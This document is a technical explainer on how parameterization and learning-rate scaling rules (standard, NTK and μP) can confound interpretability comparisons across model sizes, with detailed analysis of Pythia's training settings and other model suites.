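# Parameterization as a confound in studies of how model mechanisms change with scale

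## What is a parameterization, and how can it change what a wider network learns?

A parameterization is the rule that sets a neural network's initial weight sizes, fixed multipliers and per-layer learning rates as functions of the network's width. Width, written n, is the number of units in a layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it is the dimension of the residual stream, the vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. Anyone who trains one architecture at several widths needs such a rule, because settings that work for a narrow network often fail for a wide one. The choice of rule affects how well training goes and can also affect how far the network's internal features move from their random starting point.

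The second effect matters for interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Researchers often compare small and large members of a model suite, a family of models of several sizes released for comparison and usually trained on the same data. They tend to attribute differences in internal computation between sizes to scale, but in most suites the training settings change with size too.

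Training starts from random weights, called the initialization, whose variance the experimenter chooses. An optimizer then changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of prediction error. The learning rate scales those steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, which is how much the loss changes per small change in that weight. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate whether its gradient is large or small.

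### A case from the Pythia suite

Pythia, the standard example of a model suite, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order and with the same batch size (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). This design makes the suite attractive for work on mechanisms. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, and a circuit is the set of components, such as attention heads, that carries it out.

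The mechanism behind few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, changes with model size. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two kinds of attention head in 12 models, seven of them from Pythia, by disabling heads of each kind and measuring the loss of accuracy. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Function-vector heads compute a compact representation of the task. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt accuracy no more than disabling random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were left intact. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different models arrive at the same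 internal solutions.

The smallest Pythia model in that comparison has 70 million parameters, a width of 512, 6 layers and a peak learning rate of 0.001. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a peak learning rate of 0.00012. The shift from one kind of head to the other could come from the width, the depth, the learning rate or some combination. Yin and Steinhardt worked on the released models and could not vary the learning rate, so its possible role is an inference from the published settings.

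Other mechanisms seem to change less with scale. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. They count a circuit as faithful if the model still answers "Mary" when they replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a sentence whose answer is "John". Larger models had larger circuits for this task, but the algorithm stayed broadly the same. They left out the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models because of the computation required, so they did not directly compare circuits across the whole suite.

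A training recipe's scaling rule is everything in the recipe that changes with model size. It consists of the parameterization, the table of learning rates and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at each step. To see how a scaling rule might alter a mechanism, we need to know how it affects the features inside the network.

### Lazy training and feature learning

In the lazy regime, training changes a network's output while its internal features stay close to their initial values. Many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output, but no hidden unit learns to respond to anything new. The network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input from the training answers, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. The random initialization determines a lazy network's kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, and training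 does not improve it.

In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the internal features change substantially and adapt to the data. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, require a typical hidden unit to have an activation of order one, and a gradient step to change that activation by an amount of order one, meaning that neither quantity systematically grows or shrinks as the width n increases. They acknowledge that other researchers expect more of feature learning, such as units that a person can interpret, but argue that any reasonable definition requires at least this much change. A network's feature-learning strength is how far its features move during training.

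A network of fixed size can train in either regime. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. Two runs differ only in a constant that multiplies the output. When the constant is 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the three directions that matter. The weights barely move when it is 30, even though the loss drops.

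A strictly lazy transformer could not develop an induction head, because its attention patterns would keep their random initial form. Working language models are clearly far from this extreme, so the practical question is whether a scaling rule makes the wider models in a suite somewhat lazier than the narrower ones.

### How the output scale controls feature movement

The effect of width follows from a short calculation. The version here reduces to one hidden layer an argument that Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, give for deeper networks. Take a network with a single number x as input and n hidden units:

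hᵢ = uᵢ x

f(x) = (α/√n) · [v₁φ(h₁) + … + vₙφ(hₙ)]

The uᵢ and vᵢ are the trainable weights, initialized as random numbers with variance one. The hᵢ are the pre-activations, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each, and α is the output scale. The bracket is a sum of n terms of random sign, so its size is about √n. Dividing by √n leaves an initial output of order α.

The gradient of f with respect to vᵢ is (α/√n)φ(hᵢ). Under gradient descent, the output changes at a rate equal to the learning rate η times the sum of the squared gradients over all weights, apart from a factor for the current error. The n squared gradients for the weights vᵢ are each of order α²/n, so their sum is of order α². The weights uᵢ add another term of the same order. The output therefore moves by about ηα² per step, so networks with different α learn at the same speed only if η = η₀/α², where η₀ is a constant.

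**The speed of the features.** The gradient of f with respect to uᵢ is (α/√n)vᵢφ′(hᵢ)x, which is of order α/√n. One step changes uᵢ, and with it the pre-activation hᵢ, by about η times this amount:

change in hᵢ ≈ (η₀/α²) · (α/√n) = η₀/(α√n)

Deeper hidden layers give the same order. Each unit there sums n weight changes, and each change carries two factors of 1/√n, which together cancel the factor of n from the sum.

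The output can learn at full speed while the features barely change, because the effects of the small feature changes add up. Each hᵢ moves in the direction that is useful given its output weight vᵢ, so the n contributions to the output don't cancel. Each is about (α/√n) · η₀/(α√n) = η₀/n, so they sum to about η₀.

Now suppose α = 1 at every width. Feature movement is then of order 1/√n. At width 5,120, each feature moves √(512/5,120), or about 32%, as far per step as it does at width 512. These are the widths of the largest and smallest Pythia models. At widths of 1,024 and 2,048, the figures are 71% and 50%. The learning rate and the speed at which the output learns are the same at every width in this case, so neither would reveal the change.

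With α = 1/√n, α√n equals one, so feature movement stays at 100% at every width. The learning rate η₀/α² becomes η₀n, which rises tenfold between the same two widths. A published learning rate can therefore be interpreted only if its parameterization is known.

These percentages describe the idealized network above. They are not estimates for Pythia, which was trained with Adam and whose scaling rule needs to be examined separately.

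To compare two parameterizations, researchers usually make them match at one width, the base width, where they also tune the settings. In the notation above, α = √(n₀/n) makes the second rule match the first at base width n₀, and the two differ at larger widths. Vyas and colleagues did this with a small image-recognition network at a base width of 128. With constant α, wider networks trained more slowly and their kernels aligned less with the task, whereas under the second rule wider networks trained slightly faster.

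### Standard, neural tangent and maximal update parameterization

The rule with α = 1 is essentially the neural tangent parameterization (NTP), under which a very wide network behaves as a fixed kernel method. The rule with α = 1/√n is one way to write the maximal update parameterization (μP), which is designed to make every layer's activations change by an amount independent of width.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, introduced μP and put all such rules into a common form. Each layer has a multiplier n⁻ᵃ and an initial weight variance n⁻²ᵇ, and the learning rate scales as n⁻ᶜ. In NTP, every weight has an initial variance of one, every layer after the first has the multiplier 1/√n, and the SGD learning rate does not depend on width. Some recipes that look different in code are the same parameterization. Under SGD, moving a power of n from the initialization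 into the multiplier and adjusting the learning rate to compensate gives exactly the same training run. This is why some versions of μP have a learning rate that grows with n and others have a constant one.

Standard parameterization (SP) is what common software libraries provide by default. The initial weight variance is one over the number of inputs, and one global learning rate serves all layers. The experimenter chooses that rate anew at each size. Sources disagree on how to write its dependence on width:

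- Yang and Hu treat the library default as a constant rate and show that it makes training blow up in wide networks. Under SGD the largest stable rate falls as 1/n.
- *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which extends μP to Adam, also lists the SP rate as constant and leaves the retuning to the experimenter.
- Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, build a factor of 1/n into SP for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.
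- Vyas and colleagues use the name SP for the rule with α = 1 and explicit factors of 1/√n, which is NTP in the terms used here. They note that the library version matches it only after a suitable rescaling of the learning rate.

*Tensor Programs V* shows the blow-up in a two-layer linear network with output f(x) = (v·u)x. In SP, the entries of v have variance 1/n and those of u have variance one. One SGD step with learning rate one adds a multiple of u to v, which adds the same multiple of u·u to the output. Since u·u is a sum of n squares, each averaging one, it is close to n, or about 512 in the narrow network of the earlier example and about 5,120 in the wide one. The experimenter has to lower the learning rate to compensate.

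The same pattern appears in trained networks. When *Tensor Programs V* widened an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under SP but did not shift under μP. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves for linear networks that the best rate approaches a nonzero constant under μP as width grows, whereas under SP it drifts towards zero. Even a well-tuned SP suite would therefore use lower learning rates for larger models, so a learning rate that falls with size doesn't necessarily mean the suite's designers were careless.

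Yang and Hu also proved that, in the limit of infinite width, a parameterization in their family either learns features or reduces to a kernel method, but cannot do both. This holds if the parameterization is stable, meaning that nothing grows without bound as n increases, and if the output changes during training. NTP reduces to a kernel method, as does SP with an SGD learning rate of 1/n, where the features of a deep network again move by about 1/√n. μP learns features. For finite networks, the theorem gives a trend with width but not the amount that an SP network of ordinary width learns, and Yang and Hu stress that such networks do learn features.

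The details differ for Adam because it moves each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The table gives the SP and μP rules for a transformer trained with AdamW, using Kalra and Barkeshli's convention. The embedding turns each input token into a vector, LayerNorm rescales activations between layers, and d is the dimension of a single attention head.

| Part of the network | Setting | SP | μP |
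|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | initial variance | 1 | 1 |
| Embedding | learning rate | 1/n | 1 |
| Hidden layers | initial variance | 1/n | 1/n |
| Hidden layers | learning rate | 1/n | 1/n |
| Last layer | initial variance | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Last layer | learning rate | 1/n | 1/n |
| LayerNorm | learning rate | 1/n | 1 |
| Attention scale | multiplier | 1/√d | 1/d |

The learning-rate entries follow from the number of terms summed. A hidden unit adds up n inputs. If every incoming weight moves by the learning rate in a coordinated way, the unit's activation moves by n times that rate, so the rate must be of order 1/n to keep the movement constant as n grows. The embedding looks up one stored vector per token, and LayerNorm acts on each coordinate separately. Neither sums over the width, so a constant rate suits both. The smaller initial variance in μP's last layer serves the same purpose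 as α = 1/√n in the earlier derivation. μP divides attention scores by d instead of √d because training correlates queries and keys, the two vectors that an attention head multiplies together, and their product then grows in proportion to d.

Under Adam, then, SP slows some features more than others. With a global learning rate that scales as 1/n, the hidden layers can still move by an amount that doesn't depend on width, but the embedding moves one tenth as much per step at width 5,120 as at width 512, a factor inferred from the exponents in the table. *Tensor Programs V* makes the same argument in general terms, saying that a rate low enough to keep the fast layers of a wide SP model stable is so low that its word embeddings hardly learn. If so, a wide SP model would differ from a narrow one in how much each layer learns relative to the others, as well as in capacity, and that difference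 in learning could plausibly affect which circuit forms.

Some researchers already use μP to guard against the problem. *LpWM* (2026), which studies world models (networks that predict how an environment will change), adopts it because using a single learning rate for all layers can confound comparisons across widths. An apparent property of the learned representation may be an effect of optimization at that width. *Spectral Reach* (2026) repeats an image-classification width sweep under μP to separate the effects of width from those of the intensity of feature learning. In a width sweep, width varies across training runs while depth, data and other chosen factors stay fixed. The models in this sweep have four layers and widths from 96 to 384, with 192 as the base width.

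### Checking a parameterization in practice

Kalra and Barkeshli list three idealized assumptions behind the derivation of μP: the number of training steps stays finite while the width goes to infinity, weight updates align fully with the activations they act on, and the dataset does not grow with the model. Practical language-model training violates all three. Every Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps, about 28 times the width of the widest model. Alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete. Developers usually train larger models on more data, though Pythia is an exception.

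A coordinate check tests whether a parameterization behaves as intended. The experimenter builds the same architecture at several widths, trains each copy for a few steps, and plots the size of the activations, or of their change since initialization, against width. A flat line means the plotted quantity is the same at all widths. A rising line means it may blow up in wider networks, and a falling line shows that the layer changes less during training as the network widens.

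*Tensor Programs V* contains such a plot for a transformer over four steps of Adam. In SP, with the same learning rate at every width, the changes in the output scores and attention scores grow with width after a single step, but the change in the word embeddings does not. Under μP, all three changes stay level across widths. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), which studies initializing a large model from a smaller trained one, includes a similar plot of activation sizes over the first four steps for μP and several ways of enlarging a model. Only one of the methods becomes severely unstable as width increases.

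The check takes little compute because it needs only a few steps, which is also its main weakness. A flat plot at step four does not show that features have moved equally far by the end of a 143,000-step run, after the learning-rate schedule and weight decay have had their effect. The exponents alone also do not determine how lazy a transformer of ordinary width becomes under SP, which has to be measured on transformers trained in the usual way.

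## Which scaling rule were Pythia and similar model suites trained under?

Pythia's settings match standard parameterization with one learning rate per model. Biderman and colleagues took most of the architecture and hyperparameters from GPT-3, and they list no μP multipliers among their training settings. The learning rate nevertheless falls almost in inverse proportion to width, as μP prescribes for hidden layers, so Pythia is close to μP in those layers but far from it in its embedding.

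### Learning rate and width in Pythia

The numbers of layers, widths, numbers of heads and peak learning rates below are published values. The head dimension is the width divided by the number of heads, and the last column is calculated from the published settings.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Head dimension | Peak learning rate | Learning rate × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 0.00100 | 0.51 |
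| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 0.00060 | 0.46 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 0.00030 | 0.31 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 0.00030 | 0.61 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 0.00020 | 0.41 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 0.00016 | 0.41 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 0.00012 | 0.49 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 0.00012 | 0.61 |

The last column would be constant under an exact 1/n rule, but it varies by a factor of two, between 0.31 and 0.61, while the width grows tenfold. Comparing only the smallest and largest models, the learning rate scales as width to the power −0.92. A straight-line fit to all eight models on logarithmic axes gives −0.90.

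However, the rate falls much faster than 1/n between widths 512 and 1,024, with an exponent of −1.74, and more slowly than 1/n from 1,024 to 5,120, with an exponent of −0.57. The product in the last column shrinks across the three smallest models and is twice as large in the 12B model as in the 410M model. A study that leaves out the smallest or the largest models would therefore find a different rule from the one the end points suggest.

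Width alone does not determine the learning rate either. The 410M and 1.0B models share a rate of 0.0003 although the 1.0B model is twice as wide, while the 1.0B and 1.4B models are equally wide and have different rates. The 1.0B figure is also uncertain. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, trained each model size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Its configuration file for the deduplicated 1.0B model lists a rate of 0.00025, which would make the product of width and learning rate 0.51.

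The following comparison by layer is inferred from these settings and the exponents given earlier. The hidden layers and the output layer's learning rate stay within a factor of about two of the μP rule. The learning rates of the embedding and LayerNorm fall 8.3-fold from the narrowest Pythia model to the widest, whereas μP would hold the embedding's constant. All sizes train for 143,000 steps on a schedule of the same shape, so the ratio is the same throughout training as at the peak. No single learning rate shared by all layers would have removed the imbalance, because at any rate a hidden unit moves more relative to an embedding entry as width grows.

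Dey, Anthony and Hestness (2024), in *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization*, show the effect of such a halfway position early in training. They converted a two-layer GPT-2 model from SP to μP one change at a time, running a ten-step coordinate check at several widths after each change. Once the hidden layers' initial variance and learning rate followed the μP rule, the hidden activations stopped growing with width, but the output scores kept growing until they added a μP multiplier to the output. Pythia only loosely resembles the middle stage, because the guide's recipe uses one matrix for both embedding and output, while Pythia has a separate matrix for each and applies its falling learning rate to both.

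Pythia's three smallest models follow yet another rule, in which the peak learning rate stays the same as width grows. EleutherAI added the 14M and 31M models in November 2023 at researchers' request. These two and the 70M model all have six layers and a peak rate of 0.001, according to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Their widths are 128, 256 and 512, so the learning rate times width rises fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.51. They are the closest Pythia comes to a width sweep, although the head dimension is 32 in the first two and 64 in the third. By the same inference as before, the hidden layers in this group move more per step as width grows, while the embedding moves by the same amount.

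### Initialization

Biderman and colleagues name two initialization schemes, small-init and wang-init. In GPT-NeoX, the library EleutherAI used for training, small-init draws weights with variance 2/(5n), where n is the model width. Wang-init applies to the matrices that write into the residual stream and uses variance 4/(L²n), where L is the number of layers. Both variances scale as 1/n, as SP and μP require for hidden layers. The output layer's initial variance also scales as 1/n, which follows SP, whereas μP would use 1/n².

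Two consequences follow, again by inference. Wang-init makes the scaling rule depend on depth, because going from 6 layers to 36 cuts the variance by a further factor of 36. Small-init also sets the embedding's starting values, which are 3.2 (√10) times smaller at width 5,120 than at 512. Relative to its starting size, the embedding's movement per step therefore falls about 2.6-fold across the suite instead of 8.3-fold. The 2.6-fold figure may be more relevant, since LayerNorm rescales activations before each layer processes them.

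The largest models may not have used these schemes. The 1.0B configuration file specifies both, but EleutherAI's file for the 12B model specifies neither. If the omission means the run used the library's default, a standard deviation of 0.02 at every width, the embedding's relative movement falls about sixfold. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists an open issue about inconsistent initialization in the 6.9B model. Since EleutherAI released a checkpoint of every model at step 0, anyone can measure the initial weights directly.

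The user jacobpfau reports in *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme* that a new Pythia model built from the Hugging Face configuration starts with very different weights from the released step-0 checkpoint and trains worse. Researchers who retrain Pythia this way unintentionally change its parameterization.

### Weight decay

In the usual implementation of AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Decay alone would therefore shrink a weight to about 37% of its value in 1/(ηλ) steps. A rule that lowers η for larger models lengthens this timescale unless λ rises to compensate, and Pythia's λ does not appear to vary with model size.

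The weight decay value is uncertain. The full list of settings in Biderman and colleagues gives 0.01, but the released files for the 1.0B and 12B models both have 0.1. The files are probably the better evidence because they contain the directories and job names of actual training runs. The table includes a version for each value, calculated from the published peak learning rates and assuming that Pythia's optimizer, listed as Adam in the files, applies weight decay as AdamW does.

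| Model | Timescale in steps, λ = 0.1 | Timescales in the run, λ = 0.1 | Timescale in steps, λ = 0.01 | Timescales in the run, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 10,000 | 14.3 | 100,000 | 1.43 |
| 160M | 16,700 | 8.6 | 167,000 | 0.86 |
| 410M | 33,300 | 4.3 | 333,000 | 0.43 |
| 1.0B | 33,300 | 4.3 | 333,000 | 0.43 |
| 1.4B | 50,000 | 2.9 | 500,000 | 0.29 |
| 2.8B | 62,500 | 2.3 | 625,000 | 0.23 |
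| 6.9B | 83,300 | 1.7 | 833,000 | 0.17 |
| 12B | 83,300 | 1.7 | 833,000 | 0.17 |

These counts assume the learning rate stays at its peak. Pythia's learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so it averages about 55% of the peak, and the effective number of timescales is about 55% of the count given. With λ = 0.1, decay alone would shrink the initial weights to about 0.04% of their original size in the 70M model and 39% in the 12B model. With λ = 0.01, the figures are 46% and 91%.

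With the larger value, the smallest model retains almost none of its random initialization by the end of training, while the largest retains a good part of it. With the smaller value, every model retains a sizeable share. The timescale differs 8.3-fold between the smallest and largest models in both cases.

### Depth, head size and precision

Depth rises from 6 to 36 layers overall, but drops from 24 layers in the 410M model to 16 in the 1.0B model. Head dimension is 64 in the three smallest models, 256 in the 1.0B model, and 128, 80, 128 and 128 in the four larger ones. When the head dimension d increases from 64 to 256, the SP attention multiplier, 1/√d, halves, while the μP multiplier, 1/d, falls to a quarter.

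The 1.0B model is a poor data point for studying how individual attention heads change with scale. It has 128 heads across all its layers, a third as many as the smaller 410M model, which has 384. The 1.4B model has the same width but three times as many heads, each half as large. EleutherAI also trained the 1.0B model in bf16 instead of the fp16 used for the other models, because a loss spike late in training had ruined the fp16 run.

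Every Pythia model is trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter falls from roughly 4,300 for the smallest model to 25 for the largest. Because the models differ in size, a suite can't hold both the number of tokens and this ratio constant.

### What "controlled" meant to Pythia's designers

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia to study how language models change with size and over training, and they chose consistency across sizes over the best performance at each size. All the models compute attention and feedforward layers in parallel, though practitioners generally advise against this below 6 billion parameters. They also all use a batch of about 2.1 million tokens, which is four to eight times the standard for models under a billion parameters.

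The Pythia team trained every model twice, the second time to make the training settings more consistent across sizes. In the first version, v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens, unlike the others. The learning rate fell to zero in the 6.9B and 12B models, but only to a tenth of its peak in the rest. The second version, v1, removed both differences and took about 272,000 GPU-hours. The team does not list the peak learning rates among the changes.

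The team repeated its analyses on v1 and found that the conclusions held. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card reports no difference in benchmark performance between the versions. These results are somewhat reassuring about batch size and the end of the schedule. However, the repeated analyses covered memorization, gender bias, the effect of word frequency and benchmark scores, which all measure behaviour, and a circuit could change without much effect on these measures.

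The peak learning rate varies with model size because the designers required a scientific suite's design decisions to "reasonably adhere to common practice" for large models, and common practice is to lower the rate as models grow. Holding it at 0.001 for all sizes would have made size a cleaner variable, but the 12B model might have failed to train.

Each size in the original suite was trained with a single random seed, because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. EleutherAI later released PolyPythias, which repeats the runs of the smaller models with other seeds. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* model card, some of the runs at 160 million parameters change only the order of the data and others change only the initial weights. The repeated runs help distinguish effects of size from chance, but they don't vary the learning rate.

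Some researchers who use Pythia describe it as more controlled than it is. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, write that Pythia models share one training procedure, "varying only in parameter count", and that this cleanly isolates the effects of scale. They report that the 6.9B and 12B models tolerate more machine-generated text in fine-tuning than the 410M and 1.4B models. Their measurements may be sound, but Pythia's published training settings do not support attributing the difference to parameter count alone.

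Learning rate could also explain some of the difference between model sizes in another study. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, compared each layer's activations during training with its activations at the last checkpoint, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. After 20% of training, the 2.8B model scored 0.8 for feedforward layers and 0.7 for attention, while the 70M and 160M models scored around 0.5. They link the slower settling of small models to weight matrices that use a smaller fraction of their available dimensions, and they say this is a correlation. But the 160M model's peak learning rate is also 3.75 times that of the 2.8B model, and larger steps give a network more opportunity to drift from its early state. This explanation is an inference, and nobody can test it on the released checkpoints alone.

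Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tested how well a network's recent weight changes predict its next ones. In 30 combinations of architecture and optimizer settings for image classification, both the architecture and the training recipe systematically affected this predictability. They also applied their measures to the 70M, 160M and 410M Pythia models, which cover the steepest part of the learning-rate table, where the peak rate falls 3.3-fold while the width only doubles. If the training recipe matters in language models as it did in their image classifiers, size comparisons among these three models are especially vulnerable to confounding.

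### Other suites

Most well-known families of language models also use SP with a learning rate that falls with size. Dey and colleagues plotted the highest tuned rate against width for several of them, including GPT-3, Llama, Gopher and Chinchilla. The rates roughly follow the μP trend, which developers had found by expensive trial and error, although the rates for the largest models deviate from it somewhat. Dey and colleagues suspect that tuning at that size cost too much, or that developers chose cautious values to avoid instability.

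They also note that developers commonly reuse the hyperparameters of an earlier model of the same size. This makes repeating a Pythia finding in a second suite a weaker defence of that finding. Five of Pythia's eight sizes have the same architecture and number of non-embedding parameters as a model in OPT, Meta's 2022 suite. If two suites inherited the same table of learning rates, an effect of that table would appear in both.

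The models within older suites also differ in ways other than size. Biderman and colleagues point out that the GPT-Neo models differ in code, tokenizer and data order, and that researchers use them as a suite anyway. When training of BLOOM, a multilingual suite, became unstable, its developers returned to an earlier point in the run and skipped the text responsible, so its models did not all see quite the same data.

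OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception to the 1/n trend. In its first release in 2024, the 1B model had a width of 2,048 and a peak learning rate of 0.0004, and the 7B model had a width of 4,096 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003. The product of learning rate and width therefore rises from 0.82 to 1.23, whereas in Pythia it rises only from 0.41 to 0.49 between the 1.4B and 6.9B models, which have the same two widths. Because the learning rate changes differently with size in OLMo and Pythia, a trend found in both is stronger evidence than one found in two suites that follow GPT-3's settings, though OLMo's depth also doubles, from 16 layers to 32.

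Newer models often use something like μP. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists five openly documented projects that trained with variants of it, including ones from Cerebras, Cohere and the Falcon team. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a central μP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote.

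Kosson and colleagues use a simplified variant of μP that scales the learning rates layer by layer but omits μP's changes to the output layer and attention, because earlier experiments had found those changes unnecessary for transferring a learning rate between widths. A variant can transfer learning rates and still differ from μP in how much each layer learns, so an interpretability researcher can't tell from the label alone what a model suite holds constant.

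The most useful existing comparison is Cerebras-GPT, which the chip company Cerebras released in 2023 in both SP and μP versions. The SP suite has seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on the Pile with about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of training tokens therefore rises from roughly 2 billion for the smallest model to about 260 billion for the largest, whereas in Pythia it is the same at every size. At a single size, however, a researcher can compare two Cerebras-GPT models trained on the same data with different parameterizations. Dey and colleagues report that the μP models follow a smooth scaling law for loss much more closely than the SP models do, which they attribute to more consistent training across sizes.

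Even these pairs may differ in more than the scaling rule. The procedure that Dey and colleagues recommend for μP starts with a random search on a small model of width 256 to tune the base learning rate, the initial weight scale, and the multipliers on the embedding and output. Developers then carry the best values over to larger widths. An SP partner with hand-chosen settings would not match such a model at any width, so a difference in mechanism between the two could come from the tuned values as easily as from the way they scale.

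## Do transformers in standard parameterization learn features less as they widen?

Probably only some parts of them do. For an SP transformer trained with Adam at a learning rate of order 1/n, current theory predicts that the embedding and LayerNorm parameters learn less as the model widens, while the hidden layers learn about as much. An older, simpler prediction was that a very wide SP network doesn't learn features at all.

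### The classical prediction

Yang and Hu use an exponent r to separate the parameterizations that learn features from those that reduce to a kernel method. In a network of width n, training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by order n⁻ʳ, so the size of the change is independent of width only if r is zero. For standard parameterization under SGD with a learning rate of order 1/n, r is 1/2.

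A small example shows where this value comes from. Take a linear network with two hidden layers, h and h′, and train only the matrix W between them:

h = Ux,  h′ = Wh,  f = V·h′

The entries of U have variance one, and those of W and V have variance 1/n. The gradient of f with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is Vᵢhⱼ. One SGD step with learning rate n⁻ᶜ therefore has these effects, ignoring signs and constants:

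change in h′ᵢ ≈ n⁻ᶜ · Vᵢ · (h·h) ≈ n^(1/2 − c)

change in f ≈ n⁻ᶜ · (V·V) · (h·h) ≈ n^(1 − c)

The product h·h is about n, V·V is about one, and each Vᵢ is about 1/√n. With c = 1, the output moves by an amount of order one and each feature by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 at width 10,000. With c = 1/2, each feature moves by an amount of order one, but the output moves by about √n, or 100 at the same width. Yang and Hu reject the larger rate because their definition of stability requires the output to stay bounded as n grows. They prove that the same trade-off holds for SP at any depth.

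Yang and Hu show that a network in the kernel limit does no better on a new task after pretraining than from a random start, so pretraining would be pointless if real models behaved like this limit. They also computed word embeddings in both limits. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit.

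SP language models clearly benefit from pretraining, which doesn't match the theory. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) report a second mismatch in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*. The best learning rate for SP networks usually falls more slowly than 1/n, often closer to 1/√n. The classical analysis predicts that wide networks diverge at such learning rates.

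### Why cross-entropy loss tolerates larger learning rates

One possible explanation is that a network tolerates an excessive learning rate by "catapulting", meaning that the loss spikes early and training then settles in a flatter region where the same rate is stable. Haas and colleagues analysed this in a two-layer linear network with squared-error loss. Under SP, the learning rate still had to fall as 1/n. They also considered whether weight updates might align too poorly with activations to cause divergence, which is disputed (see below). They concluded that the loss function explains why networks tolerate such learning rates.

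Their argument separates two reasons why a layer's output changes. If a layer has initial weights W₀ and input x, then after some training

change in h = ΔW·x + W₀·Δx

The effective update, ΔW·x, comes from changes in the layer's own weights. The propagating update, W₀·Δx, passes on changes from earlier layers. An ordinary coordinate check measures only their sum, so it can miss that a layer has stopped learning if the layer's inputs are still changing.

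Counting terms gives the size of the effective updates. Under SGD, a hidden weight's gradient is of order 1/√n, because the error signal reaches it through output weights of that size. A hidden unit sums n weight changes, so with a learning rate of n⁻ᵅ its activation moves by n · n⁻ᵅ · 1/√n. An input weight's gradient is of the same order, but the number of inputs doesn't grow with width. An output weight's gradient is of order one, and the output again sums n terms. The percentages below come from these exponents and show how much a network moves per step compared with one a tenth as wide.

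| Part of the network | Effective update under SGD | Rate of order 1/n | Rate of order 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | n^(−1/2 − α) | 3% | 10% |
| Hidden layers | n^(1/2 − α) | 32% | 100% |
| Output scores | n^(1 − α) | 100% | 316% |

At a rate of order 1/√n, then, the hidden layers learn equally at every width, but the output scores, or logits, grow without bound. Haas and colleagues prove that this growth is harmless under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. They find three regimes:

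- **Stable (α of at least 1):** The logits, loss, gradients and activations all stay bounded, and feature learning vanishes with width.
- **Controlled divergence (α from 1/2 up to 1):** The logits grow with width, but the loss, gradients and activations stay bounded. At α = 1/2, hidden-layer learning doesn't depend on width.
- **Catastrophic instability (α below 1/2):** The hidden activations and the gradients diverge as well.

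Squared-error loss has no middle regime, and training fails for any α below 1, because the error signal passed back through the network is the output minus the target, which can grow without limit. If one step moves the output by 100, the next gradient is about 100 times too large, and the step after that is worse. With cross-entropy, the error signal is the softmax probability minus the target. Each entry stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits become, so very large logits only make the predictions extremely confident.

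This result is consistent with Yang and Hu's theorem. Their formula gives r = 0 for SP with a learning rate of 1/√n, and this choice violates only the condition that outputs stay bounded. They checked the largest usable learning rate by training on images with squared error, for which both analyses predict a limit of order 1/n.

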